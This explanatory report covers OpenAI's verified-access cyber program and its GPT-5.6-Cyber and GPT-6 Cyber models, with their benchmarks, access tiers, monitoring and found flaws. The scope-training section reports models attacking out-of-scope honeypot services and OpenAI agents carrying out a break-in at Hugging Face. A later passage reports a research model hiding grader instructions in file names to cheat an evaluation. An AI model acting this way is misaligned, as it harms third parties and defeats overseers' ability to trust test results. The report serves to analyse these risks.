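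SpecterOps, one of the 17 companies OpenAI named in April, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, said the model took less than a day to complete a job that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of occasional attempts. This is direct evidence of a benefit inside the program, but it is one customer's account, which OpenAI chose to quote in its announcement. It also doesn't show whether the new model was more capable, less likely to refuse the work, or both.

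### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber a rating of High. The model did better than Sol on some of the specialized tasks OpenAI trained it for, but not by enough to reach Critical, the highest rating.

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The company delayed it in August because of its hacking ability and released it on September 3.

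Irregular, an outside tester, also measured a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, a set based on real systems, while Sol solved 34 (15%).

OpenAI responded by protecting the model itself as well as limiting its users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, closer monitoring and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters). A thief with an unencrypted checkpoint could run the model without any of the safeguards OpenAI applies outside the model.

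For the next two months, the public had a model rated Critical while Red customers had a Cyber model rated only High. In April, GPT-5.5 had probably overtaken GPT-5.4-Cyber in skill in the same way. Defenders again had to choose between the more capable public model and a Cyber model that refused fewer requests.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorized vulnerability research, and rated it Critical too. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

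Most of that gain probably came from greater skill, not fewer refusals. If GPT-5.6-Cyber declined 5% of the ExploitGym tasks, as it did in the August test of requests, attempting those tasks with its usual success rate would have raised its score only from 32.1% to about 34% (32.1 ÷ 0.95).

The November scores are harder to compare with older ones because they probably come from a different setup. In June, OpenAI reported 39.5% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.5-Cyber, higher than its successor's score. In August, OpenAI switched to a new version of the test that runs in more secure, isolated environments, and GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on that version.

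Testers also disagreed about how far GPT-6 Cyber had moved ahead of Astra. OpenAI said the new model did better on most cyber tasks, even when Astra did not refuse. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither model broke into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges, so a Critical rating doesn't mean that a model can break into every target.

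### Training the model to stay within its assignment

Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester to attack only its file-sharing server, and the tester gives the job to an AI agent. The server is hard to break into, but the agent notices another company's poorly protected backup machine on the same network. Breaking into that machine might be the quickest way to reach the server, but it would also be an unauthorized attack on the other company, and the tester might be held responsible.

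OpenAI built ExploitGym Honeypot to test whether a model gives in to this temptation. The test gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation, even if it helps with the assignment.

| Model | Instructions about staying in scope | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | None | 5.51%, about 1 in 18 |
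| GPT-6 Cyber | None | 0.07%, about 1 in 1,400 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | The safety instructions OpenAI uses in deployment | None observed |

GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in during an evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

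The improvement is large, but a small rate still matters when customers run agents thousands of times. At 0.07% per run, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1000 ≈ 0.50, or 50%

Seeing no violations doesn't prove the rate is zero either. If OpenAI saw none in 1,400 runs, for example, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2% (using the common rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of runs). The test also resembles part of the training, so the model may do worse in less familiar situations.

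According to The Hacker News, OpenAI disclosed that in July an internal research model had tried to cheat on an evaluation by hiding instructions to the graders in file names. Two of the three AI graders gave it full marks. Although this was a different model, the incident is another reason for caution about test results, because it shows that an automatic grader can report success where there was none.

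Scope training mainly protects honest customers from their own agents. The model follows the limits the user sets but can't check whether the user has the right to set them. If a thief writes that a hospital's server is within the authorized scope, a model that follows its limits perfectly will attack it. OpenAI still has to rely on vetting and monitoring to stop the thief.

### More conditions for the strongest model

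By November, a company needed several approvals to get GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, most teams should start with Blue, and Red needs separate approval. Every organization in Red is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group of them and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks.

Johnson reported additional requirements for identity and account security, more frequent checks with OpenAI when a user requests high-risk actions, and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. Riley added that, by default, API requests must come from approved networks. If a criminal steals a hospital's credentials and tries them from an unapproved network, the connection should fail. The rule gives less protection against an employee who misuses the model from inside the hospital.

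Even approved users face limits on what they can ask. OpenAI refined its safeguards in both tiers against requests for help that could compromise industrial controls, interfere with equipment or endanger lives. These safeguards could hinder a water utility that needs to test its own pumps. OpenAI created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure and announced a partnership with Dragos, which specializes in securing industrial systems.

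Closer monitoring led to a dispute over data. In late October, OpenAI told members that from November 29 it would use content from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including their safeguards against misuse. This applied even to people who had opted out of sharing data for training. Security researchers objected that OpenAI might train models on their work and then compete with them.

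Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only for safety. The notice gave a broader purpose, improving the models in general. OpenAI has good reason to study risky sessions because it needs examples to improve its detection of misuse. But an independent researcher may be looking at a client's unpatched flaws and needs to know in advance who will keep the details.

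Verified access became common among the leading developers. In September, Google gave vetted defenders early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Shao reported that Google's Fairwind Program offers them the model without cyber guardrails. Anthropic moved to three access tiers in October. The developers also had a commercial reason to offer verified access. Shao cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure.

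### The flaws that AI helped to find and fix

In April, OpenAI had argued that defenders would gain if many of them got capable models early. By November, it could cite many more findings. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced fewer than a fifth as many Linux exploits.

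The Linux exploits work only for someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. In the attack on the file-sharing server, an intruder with a stolen password could use them for the second step, taking full control. GPT-6 Cyber also helped find a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code remotely.

Johnson wrote that the software's owners had patched all the flaws, but Riley wrote that Mozilla had shipped fixes for many of those in Firefox.

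These findings are evidence of what GPT-6 Cyber can do with a team of skilled researchers. They are weaker evidence for TAC, because OpenAI reported the research at launch, before most Red customers could use the model. Stronger evidence for the program would be flaws that its members fixed in their own systems and would not have found with a general model.

A clearer public benefit came on October 21, when the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026).

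The release also showed how little time defenders may have. Word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget (December 2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK (October 2026), in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, had no reports of mass exploitation by then.

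The PHP case supports the broader forecast that AI can help defenders find serious flaws before attackers do. It supports TAC in particular only if the researchers needed the program's looser safeguards. They used an OpenAI model, but they may not have needed those safeguards, because PHP's source code is public and general models can often search public code for flaws.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

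Attackers were also using AI more. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks used known techniques but were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

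On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, Newsweek, December 2026).

The use of open models fits OpenAI's April premise that hacking skills would spread beyond a few companies. People who attack with such models don't need a verified account, so a stricter TAC would not have stopped them. The Hacker News also noted growing abuse of open-weight models whose refusals had been removed. For these attacks, it is more useful to ask whether the victims had enough help.

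The British center said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which complicates OpenAI's answer to that question. Good practice means installing patches, protecting accounts and closing unnecessary connections, most of which a hospital can do without a model that writes exploits. Blue may help with some of this work, such as checking settings or testing a patch. Red is useful to a much smaller number of specialists.

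Neither the rise in attacks nor the number of flaws repaired shows whether the April forecast was right. Nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded if OpenAI had kept its models from defenders. The number of repairs isn't a measure of attacks either, because a fix to the Linux kernel doesn't protect a hospital that is still running last year's version.

### What would count as misuse of the program

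The resold access is the part of the British report most relevant to TAC. OpenAI forbids members to sell or share their access, and its hardware keys and approved networks make this harder. But the resold access could also come from ordinary accounts, stolen business credentials or another company's models. The report would count against TAC only if some of the resold accounts were TAC-verified.

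Even a confirmed case of misuse wouldn't show how common misuse is without the number of approved accounts and the share of misuse that OpenAI detects. The membership figures OpenAI gave in April were targets, so they don't show how many members there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had approved 5,000 accounts and caught 5 of them helping attackers, or 0.1%. If its monitors catch only one such account in four, the true number would be 20, or 0.4%. If OpenAI had approved only 500 accounts, the 5 it caught would be 1%.

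The amount of harm would also depend on the tier. Sol would probably refuse a criminal in Blue who asked for an exploit chain, just as it would refuse an unverified user, since the August test found almost no difference between the two. In Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber would nearly always attempt the request. One bad actor in Red could therefore do more damage than several in Blue, which a single misuse rate for the whole program would not show.
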